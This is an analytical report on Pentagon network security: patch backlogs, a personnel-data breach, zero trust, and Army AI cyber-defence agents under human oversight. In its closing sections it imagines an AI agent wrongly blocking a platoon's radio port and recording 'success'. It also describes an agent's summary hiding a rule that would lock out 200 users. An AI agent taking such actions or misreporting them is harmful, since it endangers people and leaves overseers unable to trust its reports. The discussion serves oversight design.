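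- DISA offered mobile apps with known flaws, including one that could let an attacker run malicious code on Android devices. The flaw had been public since August 2020.

One of the 12 reports, from 2020, followed up on the work of red teams, the department's own specialists who attack its networks to test them. Auditors found that organizations had not consistently fixed the flaws the red teams showed them, so a lack of information can't fully explain the backlog.

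The finding about DISA is awkward for Stanton because his agency was distributing the vulnerable apps. The summary's only advisory on mobile apps dates from February 2023, before he became director. In a 2021 report, auditors also credited organizations that scanned IT products for flaws before buying or using them.

The twelve reports can't show how common these failures are, because auditors choose subjects where they expect problems and examined only a small part of the network. The department has completed a high share of the auditors' recommendations, but it may still have the same weaknesses in systems they didn't examine.

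The Department of War's Office of Inspector General connected the backlog to AI more than ten weeks before Stanton did. It warned that the latest AI models, in an adversary's hands, would outpace the department's ability to detect and respond to threats, and it urged officials to reconsider how quickly they manage flaws and patches. DISA's director was on the distribution list. Stanton's September warning had support from the department's own auditors, though they gave no tenfold figure.

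The Pentagon's independent test office can also check how well networks withstand realistic attacks. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. A smaller office can test fewer systems, so it could publish fewer findings even if the networks had not improved.

### Whether the neglect goes back three decades

In May 1996, three decades before Stanton's speech, GAO reported that DISA had carried out test attacks on about 38,000 Defense Department computers over several years. The testers got in 65% of the time, and the organizations that ran the computers detected only about 4% of the successful attacks.

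Two years later, in 1998, intruders entered military computers through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. A patch already existed, but the department had not installed it on those machines. Investigators traced the break-ins, which they called Solar Sunrise, to two teenagers in California and a young man in Israel. Together with the audits since 2018, the break-ins support Stanton's timescale, though they don't show that neglect was constant or equally bad throughout.

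The Pentagon's systems have had at least one major upgrade in the past 30 years, contrary to Raw Story's claim that they had gone nearly that long without any. In 2016, Defense Secretary Ash Carter ordered the whole department to move to Windows 10 by January 2017, which meant upgrading about four million computers. The department missed the deadline, and parts of it were still upgrading in 2018, but the project replaced the operating system on most of its desktop computers and put many of them on a common configuration. Microsoft has since ended ordinary support for Windows 10, so the department needed another upgrade less than a decade after ordering that one.

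The Joint Regional Security Stacks produced worse results. The department began installing these racks of firewalls and monitoring equipment at regional sites in 2014, to replace the separate defenses at individual bases and give everyone a shared view of attacks. In 2019, the inspector general found that the stacks had reduced the number of routes open to attackers. But some of the tools didn't meet users' needs, and the department had installed stacks before training all the operators. The test office had already concluded that the stacks did not help defenders stop realistic attacks and recommended pausing the installation. In 2021, the department decided to phase them out.

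The Defense Intelligence Agency has also been modernizing the department's top-secret network, which dates from the early 1990s. Stanton told the Senate in March about other improvements to the communications network, including undersea cables, faster fiber on land and equipment that can switch between military and commercial satellites.

A department can buy new equipment every few years and still neglect the patches, training and records that keep it secure. The security stacks were a major upgrade, but they added to the technical debt because operators had to maintain them for years after the department decided to replace them. Stanton's own wording suggests that the networks need better maintenance, whereas the phrase "no major upgrades" implies that they need new systems.

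### The personnel-data breach

Two weeks after Stanton's speech, the public learned of a serious breach at the Defense Manpower Data Center, which keeps the Pentagon's personnel records. *Military personnel data exposed in breach, agency warns* (Oliverio, 2026) described a letter the agency was sending to people whose data had been exposed. On 28 September a defense official said the breach affected 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died.

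The files included names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and job specialties, according to Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026). A foreign intelligence service could use the job specialties to identify people in sensitive posts, which makes the breach a security concern as well as a privacy one.

The official told reporters that "a small number of unauthorized users" had access from October 2025 to July 2026, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). Cluley (2026) wrote in *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* that they got in through a flaw in a file-sharing system, which the center took nine months to find and patch. The data on the server was unencrypted.

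The published accounts don't identify the software or establish whether a patch was available before July. If one was, the center had deferred maintenance in the way Stanton described. If the flaw was a zero-day, prompt patching could not have prevented the initial break-in. Encryption and better monitoring could have limited the damage in either case.

Two Marines, one on active duty and one a veteran, sued the department on 20 October, accusing it of taking nearly nine months to discover the breach, according to Law360's *Marines Sue DOD Over Data Breach Affecting 3M People*. The plaintiffs want to bring the case on behalf of everyone affected (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before data breach, Marines’ lawsuit says*).

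Richards (2026) reports in *Class action alleges Department of War failed to protect data* that the plaintiffs accuse the department of breaking its own rule requiring system owners to check logs for suspicious activity at least weekly. At least 36 weekly checks should have taken place while the intruders had access. The long delay in detecting them is good evidence of poor monitoring, but it doesn't prove that nobody checked the logs. Staff may have missed the activity, or the system may not have recorded it clearly.

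Their complaint also cites a July 2026 inspector general's report, which they say found the department's information security program ineffective for five years. The summary of DoW OIG's *The DoW’s FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) states that its results do not fully represent the department's overall rating. DoD OIG's review the previous year made 12 recommendations, which the department had accepted but not yet carried out when the review came out. The inspector general removed the ratings for 2021 to 2024 from the public version. A poor department-wide rating would be only indirect evidence about one file server.

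Both men also report fraudulent debit card charges, of $317.91 and $271.19. Richards does not list card numbers among the exposed data, so the charges may have another cause. Defense officials said they had found no evidence of misuse. The plaintiffs are suing under the Privacy Act of 1974 and allege that the department's failure was willful and intentional, which is harder to prove than carelessness. As of 23 October there was no settlement.

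No public account attributes the breach to AI. The access began about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although attackers were already using less capable AI tools by then. A few people opening unencrypted files through one flaw would not have needed AI. The center fixed the flaw as soon as it found it, so most of the harm came from the months it went undetected.

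## Maintaining the network like a weapon: patches, standard designs and zero trust

Stanton wants the armed forces to maintain their networks as they do tanks and aircraft. That means installing patches promptly, replacing one-off systems with standard ones, and adopting zero trust so that an intruder can't go far. All three address real weaknesses but carry risks, and two of the department's main deadlines are poorly aligned.

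### What a weapon's upkeep involves

An Army tank company has to know each day how many of its tanks can fight. Crews inspect each tank before and after using it and write down the faults. Mechanics service it on a schedule, even if nothing has broken. A serious fault takes the tank out of use unless someone with the commander's authority approves limited use in writing. Crews must pass a gunnery test to qualify. The commander reports the results to higher headquarters and is accountable for them.

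Maintaining a network like a weapon would mean regularly counting the systems that are patched and still supported, planning replacements before support ends, requiring operators to pass a test on their own equipment, and making a commander responsible for all of it.

The department has been weakest on the last of these. At the TechNet Augusta conference in Georgia on 20 August, Stanton criticized its reliance on "plans of action and milestones" (Jamison, 2026, *Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton Calls for Standardized Joint Force Networks*). In such a plan, a system's owner lists a known weakness and says who will fix it and by when. Once an official accepts the plan, the system can keep running with the flaw, and postponing the deadline may be easier than fixing it. The organization that kept its outdated Ivanti devices did so under an approved plan. Stanton wants to treat these weaknesses as deferred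 maintenance and have commanders account for the operational risk.

Stanton had already told senators in March that the network was a "critical weapons system", according to Edwards (2026) in *Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton on Network Warfare Shift, Zero Trust*. In December 2025, he gave contractors four agency priorities and put readiness first, ahead of campaigning, continuous modernization and lethality. Villasana (2025) wrote in *DISA director calls for strengthened industry partnerships to deliver integrated capabilities* that Stanton wanted new equipment to arrive with the doctrine, training and people needed to run it.

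### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a tank, which wears out gradually and mostly through use, a network can become unready overnight without anyone touching it. An office that had installed every Microsoft patch by 7 September 2026 would have had almost no fully patched machines the next day, when Microsoft released fixes for 974 flaws. A monthly readiness report would look excellent or terrible depending on the day somebody compiled it. A better measure is how long machines stay unpatched after each release.

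A company with 90% of its tanks working has most of its fighting power, but if 90% of a network's computers are patched, an intruder may still get in through one of the rest. Rating systems separately can also make a mission look more reliable than it is. Stanton told the Senate Armed Services Committee that his staff organize their defenses around "mission threads", the systems a commander depends on for a particular task. If a thread runs through five systems and each independently works 95% of the time, all five work at once only about 77% of the time.

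The comparison with weapons is least useful when the enemy is already inside the network. Intruders at the Defense Manpower Data Center, for example, had access for nine months. A patch closes the flaw an intruder came through, but it doesn't remove any accounts or hidden programs the intruder has since created. Operators therefore have to hunt for intruders even on fully patched machines, which is closer to patrolling than to maintenance. Stanton allowed for this in his March testimony, when he described a move from chasing individual alerts to campaigning against "systemic vulnerabilities and coordinated threat actors".

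The comparison does hold for neglect, which builds up in both weapons and networks and is easy to hide until the equipment fails. The comparison also gives commanders a familiar reason to release a system for repairs. A commander who would never send out a tank with bad brakes may not know that the manufacturer stopped supporting the unit's fuel-ordering server two years ago.

### Deadlines for installing patches

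The department has long handled urgent flaws through alerts that identify the flaw and the required fix and set a deadline. Each organization has to report that it has complied or file a plan to comply later, so how long a flaw stays open depends on the deadline and on how readily officials accept those plans. Stanton demanded in September that operators stop postponing patches, but his November remarks, as Harper reported them, did not include a new deadline for the whole department.

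Since June, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 has required civilian agencies to set repair times by risk (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). They can no longer rely on CVSS severity scores for this (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). The new limit is three days, according to the headline of iTnews' *US gov shortens cyber fix window to three days*, though this presumably applies only to the most urgent flaws.

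The 2019 rule gave agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws. If attackers have an exploit two days after a patch is released and agencies take all the time allowed, counted from the release, their systems are exposed for one day under a three-day limit, compared with 13 days under the old rule. CISA can't impose its directives on the Pentagon, but the new rule is a useful public benchmark for what Stanton is asking of the military.

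### When a patch causes the outage

On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went down "during scheduled routine maintenance", the agency said. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused some systems to "not come back up". AI had helped find the PHP flaws.

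The two explanations are compatible, because the scheduled maintenance may have been the PHP patching. Several sources gave the same cause as Clayton, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. Officials said the agency's mission-critical capabilities stayed fully operational (Outlook India, *'When You're Big And Powerful, Things Happen'*, 2026), although the outage disrupted classified exchanges at its Fort Meade headquarters. The network appeared to be working again by 20 November, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026).

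The outage came at least 17 days after the alert, so haste does not easily explain it. Clayton seems to regard such failures as a consequence of keeping up with repairs. He said on 22 November that there would be more "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service", as quoted in *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026).

More testing doesn't always help, either. Microsoft traced its worldwide outage of 11 November in part to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun deploying over the summer. The fix had run for months before the outage, so a week of trials would probably have missed the defect.

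Whether to wait for a test comes down to a comparison. Installing a patch immediately is the better choice if:

Chance of an attack during the wait × harm from an intrusion > reduction in the chance of an outage × harm from an outage

Suppose testing a patch for a week before installing it would cut the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%. On an office network where an intrusion would do 20 times as much harm as an outage, waiting makes sense only if the chance of an attack that week is below 0.075%. On a circuit carrying radio traffic for troops under fire, an outage might do as much harm as an intrusion, so waiting would make sense up to a 1.5% chance of attack. The two therefore need different patching deadlines, with a shorter one for the office network.

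Operators can reduce the risk by patching in stages. They might patch 100 of their 10,000 machines, watch for trouble and then patch the rest. If a patch breaks one machine in 50, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the first 100 will fail. If it breaks one in 1,000, the chance is only about 10%, so operators also need a quick way to restore the old version. The method depends on the first 100 machines resembling the other 9,900. On much of the Pentagon's network they don't, a problem that Stanton's second remedy is meant to address.

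### Standard designs

In his Augusta speech, Stanton argued that nobody can work out the second- and third-order effects of a change without understanding the network it affects. AFCEA's *DISA's Stanton* (2026) quotes him as saying that a network of "bespoke, unique solutions that you can't see" makes that impossible, because operators can't define limits for a change or "bound the risk".

For example, suppose an administrator blocks a type of connection that only an obsolete file-sharing program is supposed to use, but a technician at one base has set up the fuel depot's ordering system to use it too. The block closes the weakness but also stops the fuel orders, and a few days later aircraft are short of fuel. If all bases had the same ordering system with the same settings, a test at one of them would have revealed the problem. If 50 bases each had a different setup, the administrator would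 need to keep a record of every setup and test each one.

Stanton compared the design he wants to Lego bricks, which people can combine in many ways because the connections are standard. He said an Army headquarters using the service's new command and control system should be able to "snap in" when it moves into the Pacific or the Middle East, but can't yet.

The largest current test of the idea is the move to DoDNet, a common network that DISA runs. Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has told DISA to take over the everyday IT that the 11 combatant commands run themselves, on both the unclassified network and SIPRNet, the network for secret information. *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands* (Harper, 2026) reported that the project covers about 231,000 users at roughly 200 sites and must be complete by 30 September 2028, the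 end of the fiscal year.

The schedule is demanding. At the end of August 2026, DISA was still asking companies what they could do. If the work had begun the next day, DISA would have needed to move about 9,200 users a month. If it begins in September 2027, DISA will need to move nearly 18,000 a month. DISA asked bidders for examples of comparable projects with about 20 locations and 12,000 users, about a twentieth of the users in this one. It also wanted companies that had worked out what was on a network they hadn't managed before while replacing its hardware, so it evidently expects to discover machines during the project.

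Even complete success would leave most of the network unchanged, because the 231,000 users are less than 6% of the more than 4 million people on the department's networks.

### Identical systems share identical flaws

In 2003, seven security experts led by Dan Geer warned that the world's dependence on Microsoft software let a single flaw threaten most computers at once. The same objection applies to Stanton's plan. Suppose the Pentagon has 10,000 machines, and attackers have an independent 10% chance each year of finding a serious zero-day in each design it uses.

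| | One design | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Machines exposed by one zero-day | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Average number of machines exposed per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of at least one zero-day in a year | 10% | 65% |
| Chance that every machine is exposed in a year | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Variety in designs doesn't change the average here. It makes it harder for an enemy to shut down the whole network, but easier for a spy who needs only one way in. Wartime commanders have good reason to fear the shutdown more than the spying.

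Faulty updates spread in the same way. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They failed together because they were all running the same program. Senator Rosen's March warning about bad code also applies to faulty updates.

The Pentagon's current mix of systems protects it less than the table suggests. The department didn't plan the mix, and supposedly different systems often share parts. For example, ten offices may have bought ten products that all use PHP. Each extra design also needs its own patches, tests and trained staff, and the department has fallen behind on all three.

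The Lego comparison suggests a partial answer, since bricks can differ as long as their connections match. The department could require common data formats, connections and records while buying routers from two makers and keeping backup circuits on different equipment from the main ones. But Stanton also wants operators to train on standard equipment, as tank crews do, which favors identical machines. A few well-maintained designs would probably serve him better than either one or hundreds, though training would cost more than with a single design.

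### How zero trust limits an intruder

Older networks resemble an office building with a guard at the front door and no locks inside. Anyone who gets past the guard can try every room. Zero trust removes the assumption that people and machines inside are safe. Stanton summarized it for the Senate as "never trust, always verify". When a supply sergeant opens a parts database, for example, the network might go through these steps:

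1. It checks the sergeant's identity with a smart card and a PIN.
2. It checks that the laptop belongs to the department and has current patches.
3. A policy server compares the request with the rules. Supply staff may read this database from a healthy machine, but may not copy all of it.
4. A policy enforcement point, which may be a gateway or a program on the server, opens a connection to that database and nothing else.
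5. The network records what the sergeant does and repeats the checks. If the laptop starts scanning other machines, the enforcement point cuts it off.

Microsegmentation applies the same principle between machines. Administrators divide the network into small zones, sometimes with a single program in each, and allow only the connections the work requires. On an open network of 1,000 machines, each can contact the other 999, so there are 999,000 possible one-way connections. If each machine needs to reach only five others, administrators can block 99.5% of those connections and leave 5,000 open.

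Suppose an intruder uses a zero-day to take over a web server. On the open network, the intruder can immediately try to attack every other machine. With microsegmentation, the server can reach only the five machines it works with, and any attempt to contact any other machine fails and may raise an alarm. To go further, the intruder needs a second flaw in one of those five or a stolen identity that the rules allow through. Zero trust therefore removes most of the connections an attacker could use to chain minor flaws together.

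Stanton described a military version in November. A corps commander, who may lead tens of thousands of soldiers, might decide during a battle to accept data from an unverified source. The design would confine that risk to the commander's own part of SIPRNet. Anything sent from there to the rest of the network would first pass through a security device.

Zero trust works only as well as its rules and the equipment that enforces them. That equipment runs software too, and a zero-day in it can put an intruder where the checks take place. An intruder who controls the web server can also use its permitted connections, and may be able to steal everything in the database the server legitimately uses.

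A reported breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform, may be an example. The Air Force built the platform on zero trust to handle personnel data, pay, logistics and maintenance. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) cites a source who said intruders exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, which administrators use to manage the rest of the cloud. Contractors reportedly discovered the breach while patching a vulnerability. The department has not officially confirmed the attack, and an official in the chief information officer's office said the reporting relied on leaked information.

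John Kindervag, who devised the zero trust model and now works for the security company Illumio, told Bernstein that when a system described as zero trust fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". He was not speaking about Cloud One in particular. His point that zero trust is a strategy, not a checklist, is a fair warning to a department that is working through a checklist to meet a deadline. But if every failure is by definition a mistake in applying the model, no breach could count as evidence against the model. Buyers need to know how often ordinary administrators get the policy right.

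### Thunderdome and the 2027 deadline

Thunderdome, DISA's version of zero trust, combines cloud-based gateways that check users, equipment that controls traffic between sites, and firewalls close to the applications they protect. In 2023 the agency gave Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year agreement worth up to about $1.9 billion to expand its use. Stanton told the senators in March that Thunderdome was "proven" and was spreading rapidly as defense agencies moved to DoDNet. He gave no user numbers or test results in the open session to support this.

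The whole department is supposed to reach "target level" zero trust by 30 September 2027, the end of the fiscal year. Its 2022 strategy defined that level as 91 activities, such as keeping an inventory of devices and requiring more than a password to log in. An organization can complete all 91 activities and still write rules that let too much through.

Public evidence of progress is thin, and some of it is discouraging. GAO had already found business programs without plans to meet the deadline. On 9 November 2026, with less than 11 months left, DISA was looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide system for managing identities and access. The agency called this "the critical first layer" of its zero trust design, according to Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*. The department already checks identities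 in other ways, but a prototype started this late is unlikely to serve everyone by September 2027.

Davies's memo says moving to DoDNet will place the combatant commands in a zero trust environment, but they have until the end of fiscal year 2028 to move, a year after the zero trust deadline. Commands that move late will have to bring their old networks up to target level shortly before leaving them, or miss the zero trust deadline. Upgrading networks that are about to close would be poor value, so it might be better for some commands to openly declare a short delay.

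Stanton himself doubts that untrained staff could run the equipment. At the November conference he asked whether anyone in the audience had operated a zero trust environment, and listed the traffic controllers, firewalls, enforcement points and segments an operator would have to configure. Harper reported him saying that, without a training program, it "is a dream" to give a combatant command such a complex system and expect its staff to adjust it properly during a fight. DISA is developing the training while it builds the network.

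The warning has a precedent in the Joint Regional Security Stacks, which the department installed before it had trained all the operators. An operator who makes zero-trust rules too strict may cut off a unit that has just moved or an ally who has just joined the operation. After complaints, the same operator may loosen the rules so much that the expensive equipment lets almost everything through.

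### Money and authority

The department asked for $977 million for zero trust in fiscal year 2025, about 7% of its request for cyberspace activities and roughly $240 for each user. That request predates the current plans. In the open part of the March hearing, neither Davies nor Stanton said how much money they had for clearing the maintenance backlog. Davies expected to eliminate inefficient spending, and said she would finally be able to see what the department was spending on cloud computing under a successor to its main cloud contract. Such savings may help eventually, but the department must first pay to move users and replace old equipment.

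Authority is becoming more centralized. Davies told the senators that the department was unifying its IT and cybersecurity program under her, and that she oversees DISA and the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate. *DOD's CIO says it's time to rethink the Pentagon's technology playbook* (Graham, 2026) reports that by July her office was shifting from its traditional role as a backend policy shop to a more strategic one. She can review the technology budgets that the military services propose and object to them, but the services still write them and Congress decides what to fund. Stanton's command can order a service to install a patch but can't supply the money to replace a server too old to run it.

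Centralization also complicates Stanton's demand that commanders answer for unpatched systems. A tank commander controls the tank and can call on mechanics. Once a combatant command has moved to DoDNet, its commander will still depend on the network in a fight, but DISA will maintain much of it. If an intruder then gets in through an unpatched flaw, DISA's director may be the officer most accountable.

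## Using AI agents to defend military networks

Patching and standardizing the Pentagon's networks will take years. Stanton also wants AI agents to take over part of the defense, because people can't respond quickly enough to automated attacks. The Army already uses AI agents, supervised by people, to search the department's network for intruders, but Army leaders have given little evidence of how well the agents work.

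### The case for automation

An attacker's agent can try one route into a network, fail and try another within seconds, while a defender who needs a person to approve each response may still be reading the first alert. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, described the defense of the network as "moving at machine speed", according to Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents*. He said the Army could not rely on people alone to find and respond to every potential flaw in time.

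Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made a related argument on the day of Stanton's September speech. *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says* (Graham, 2026) also quotes her as saying the department must use its skilled people "in a much more effective way". *Pentagon CIO replaces White House national cyber director after tech outages* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the White House chose her on 20 November as the temporary replacement for its national cyber director.

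The defenders' workload is as much of a problem as the speed of attacks. The Army's network command faces 1.2 million cyberattacks a day, according to AFCEA. Most are presumably automated probes that ordinary defenses block. But if one in 1,000 took an analyst ten minutes, that would add up to 200 hours of work a day, or 25 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Ten times as many attacks would require 250 analysts, and the department is already short of about a tenth of its cyber workforce.

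Response speed matters less in a long intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy network took more than five hours. A person who approved each response within ten minutes could have stopped it, if someone had picked the right alert out of thousands. Agents can help sort alerts without having permission to change anything on the network.

### Project Griffin

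Project Griffin is the Army's main attempt to automate its response to cyberattacks. It grew out of an April 2026 Pentagon wargame, described in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Officials asked technology companies how the Army should respond if an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once.

The Army then narrowed about 20 ideas to three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Besides Griffin, it chose to expand Panoptic Junction, which already identifies threats, so that the system can also act on them. The Army also plans to use agents to test the security of its network and suppliers.

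In August the Army asked industry to build Griffin's central system, the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON), for the Army's part of the department's network. The requirements in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* and DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) amount to this process:

1. IRON collects alerts from the Army's sensors almost as soon as they appear.
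2. It estimates which alerts are real attacks and which are false alarms.
3. It compares its confidence with thresholds that administrators have set for different levels of response.
4. If its confidence is high enough, it acts through existing security tools, for instance by disconnecting a machine or blocking traffic.
5. It opens or updates a service ticket to record what it did.

The Army listed seven kinds of action, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws. Administrators must be able to audit and adjust the thresholds, reverse an agent's commands, and use a "master kill switch" to stop more serious pending actions.

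The thresholds matter because real attacks are rare among harmless events. For example, a network might record a million events a day, 100 of them from real attacks. A system that recognizes 99% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 would flag 99 attacks and about 1,000 harmless events. If it acted on all of them, about ten of every 11 actions would affect legitimate users. That error rate might be tolerable for a block lasting a few minutes, but not for disconnecting a server. Administrators can raise the threshold to reduce these mistakes, but the system will then miss more attacks.

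Cost is another constraint. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Wayne Sok, an Army product manager, warned bidders against offering a cheap pilot that became expensive later. If it cost one cent to have a model examine each of the 1.2 million daily attacks, the bill would be about $4.4 million a year. Simpler programs would have to filter out most events first.

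More than 100 companies or teams submitted ideas, and the Army cut the field to ten and then two. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reported that in late October the Army named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor, as the winners for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total. That is less than 0.3% of what the department requested for zero trust in fiscal year 2025. Griffin is therefore at the prototype stage, and the article gives no test results or date for wider use.

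### Task Force Lexington

In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten service members and civilians who build and train AI agents for the command. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026), the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" by August, which searched the department's network every day alongside its cyber protection elements. Other agents acted as red teams and carried out test attacks.

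The task force gives each agent a job that a person would otherwise do, such as developer, data engineer or host analyst (who checks individual machines for signs of an intruder). Each agent has a job qualification record, as a soldier would, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). After training, an agent goes on a mission while a person watches. If it makes a mistake, the staff correct and retrain it.

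By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made of agents, including network analysts and analytic support, though that is a long way from fielding one. Human cyber protection teams hunt for intruders and strengthen the defenses of important networks. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents first practice in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, before staff gradually let them into the Army's network.

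People remain responsible for every risk. Eubank said in October that all the agents' work was "human-in-the-loop", which normally means a person approves an action before the agent takes it. A governance board decides which routine tasks an agent may eventually do unsupervised. But *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) also reports that the agent teams checked in with their human team daily. If that is the only check on some tasks, an agent could take many actions before anyone reviews them. In August, Eubank had described people as both "in and on the loop". Someone on the loop watches and can intervene, but doesn't approve each step.

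Eubank gave only one performance figure, saying that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. That is about 90 times as fast in calendar time. In Ceder's account, he didn't identify the task or compare the quality of the results. He also said that none of the agents had strayed from their limits. Neither statement shows how many intruders the agents found, how many they missed or how often they raised false alarms.

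The gains are easier to accept when a tool helps analysts but leaves the decisions to them. The U.S. Army's *Speed as a weapon* describes NimbusAI, which lets analysts query large collections of network data in ordinary language. An analyst can check an answer against the data before acting on it.

The task force also shares its tools with DCDC, so Stanton's command may soon have to decide what those tools are allowed to do on the wider network.

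### Access to Anthropic's models

Eubank said in August that his command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, the most capable models companies sell. He cited the price of tokens and a lack of AI governance. Other parts of the department use such models, but in 2026 a dispute with Anthropic, one of the leading suppliers, restricted their access to its models.

The dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department responded with the supply-chain designation. Davies's March memo allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products, a period that ended on 2 September.

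A month after the memo, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, then among the strongest models for finding software flaws. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that the White House was planning a way around the designation to give agencies wider access to Mythos Preview. That plan dates from April and doesn't show what access military cyber units have now.

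Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal judge in California called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the designation and upholding Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

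Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear its case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they would probably agree, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

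The Pentagon can still buy leading models elsewhere, including from OpenAI, whose models solved Zero Energy. US Cyber Command was already building systems that let operators switch between models, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Operators still have to retest an agent after switching, because an agent that behaved safely with one model may behave differently with another.

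### What operators have to understand

Stanton's conditions apply whichever company supplies the model. DefenseScoop reported that he asked his audience in September, "Do you know what the agent's doing? Can you code?" He also asked whether they understood ports and protocols, and "sequence, selection and iteration", which are the basic building blocks of a program (doing steps in order, choosing between them and repeating them).

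This knowledge helps an operator catch a mistake that looks reasonable in a summary. For example, an agent might write a short program that goes through the day's failed logins and blocks any address with more than five. The agent's summary might read "blocked 12 suspicious addresses". An operator who can read the program would notice that it counts failures by address, even though 200 people at one headquarters share a single address, so six mistyped passwords could disconnect all of them.

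The department is changing its training, though it isn't clear that the new courses will meet Stanton's standard. Mark Gorak, a senior official in Davies's office, said on 17 November that AI would become "a fundamental requirement in training" for all 79 cybersecurity roles (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). He did not describe the curriculum in the remarks Vincent reported. A course on using AI tools would not by itself teach anyone to code or recognize what a port is for.

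Gorak also wants to hire people by testing them on a cyber range, under a strict time limit and with help from AI. This should be a better guide than a résumé to whether they can do the job. But Stanton needs people who can tell when the AI is wrong, so the test would have to include some misleading answers from the AI. The department is short 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, so it will be tempted to accept candidates who can only operate the tools.

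### The infantryman's radio

In Stanton's example, an agent's configuration change cuts an infantryman's radio link during a fight. Stanton called that "an unacceptable risk", but he didn't describe the change. The radio is software-defined, meaning that software largely controls its signals.

A platoon's radio traffic reaches the headquarters that directs artillery through a satellite terminal and a military gateway. The platoon moves overnight and connects through a different terminal. In the morning it comes under fire, and its radios send long bursts of encrypted data from an address that is new to the gateway, through a port that office networks rarely use. An AI agent monitoring the gateway mistakes the bursts for stolen data leaving the network and blocks the port.

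The suspicious traffic stops, so the agent records a success. The soldiers can still talk to each other over short distances, but they can't call for artillery or report the fault over the link they have lost. Other units that used the same port switch to a backup circuit, which slows under the extra load. The agent may then classify the surge in traffic as a second attack.

An operator who knew the protocol could have recognized the bursts as radio traffic, and one who had read the agent's rules could have seen that they made no exception for a unit that had just moved. Griffin's proposed undo function would restore the port quickly, but only after someone realized that the block was why the platoon had gone silent.

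Military units normally have backup communications, as Stanton told the Senate in March, so one bad change shouldn't cut them off. The backups offer less protection if an agent applies the same faulty rule to every route.

### Digital twins

Stanton suggested predicting such effects with digital twins, which are software copies of a network. Some twins use the settings of each router and firewall to calculate where traffic would go. Others run the devices' actual software, which takes more computing power but can reveal bugs that a calculation would miss.

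To test the port block, operators would first list the connections that must keep working, including the one from the platoon's terminal to the artillery headquarters. They would then apply the block to the twin and check every connection on the list. The platoon's link would fail in the twin, but the real gateway would be unchanged.

The test works only if the twin matches the network. If each device in the twin has a 99% chance of being correct, a circuit that passes through ten devices has about a 90% chance of being entirely correct. The organization that wrongly told DCDC it had no Ivanti devices would probably have left them out of a twin as well. An accurate copy also soon goes out of date. Eubank expected the Army's network to have changed within 90 days, Southwest Ledger reported. In the platoon's case, a twin from the previous evening would still show the old terminal.

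Some things are hard to copy in a digital twin, such as enemy jamming or the way soldiers improvise when a link fails. A detailed twin would also give an intruder a map of the network, so it would need its own strong protection.

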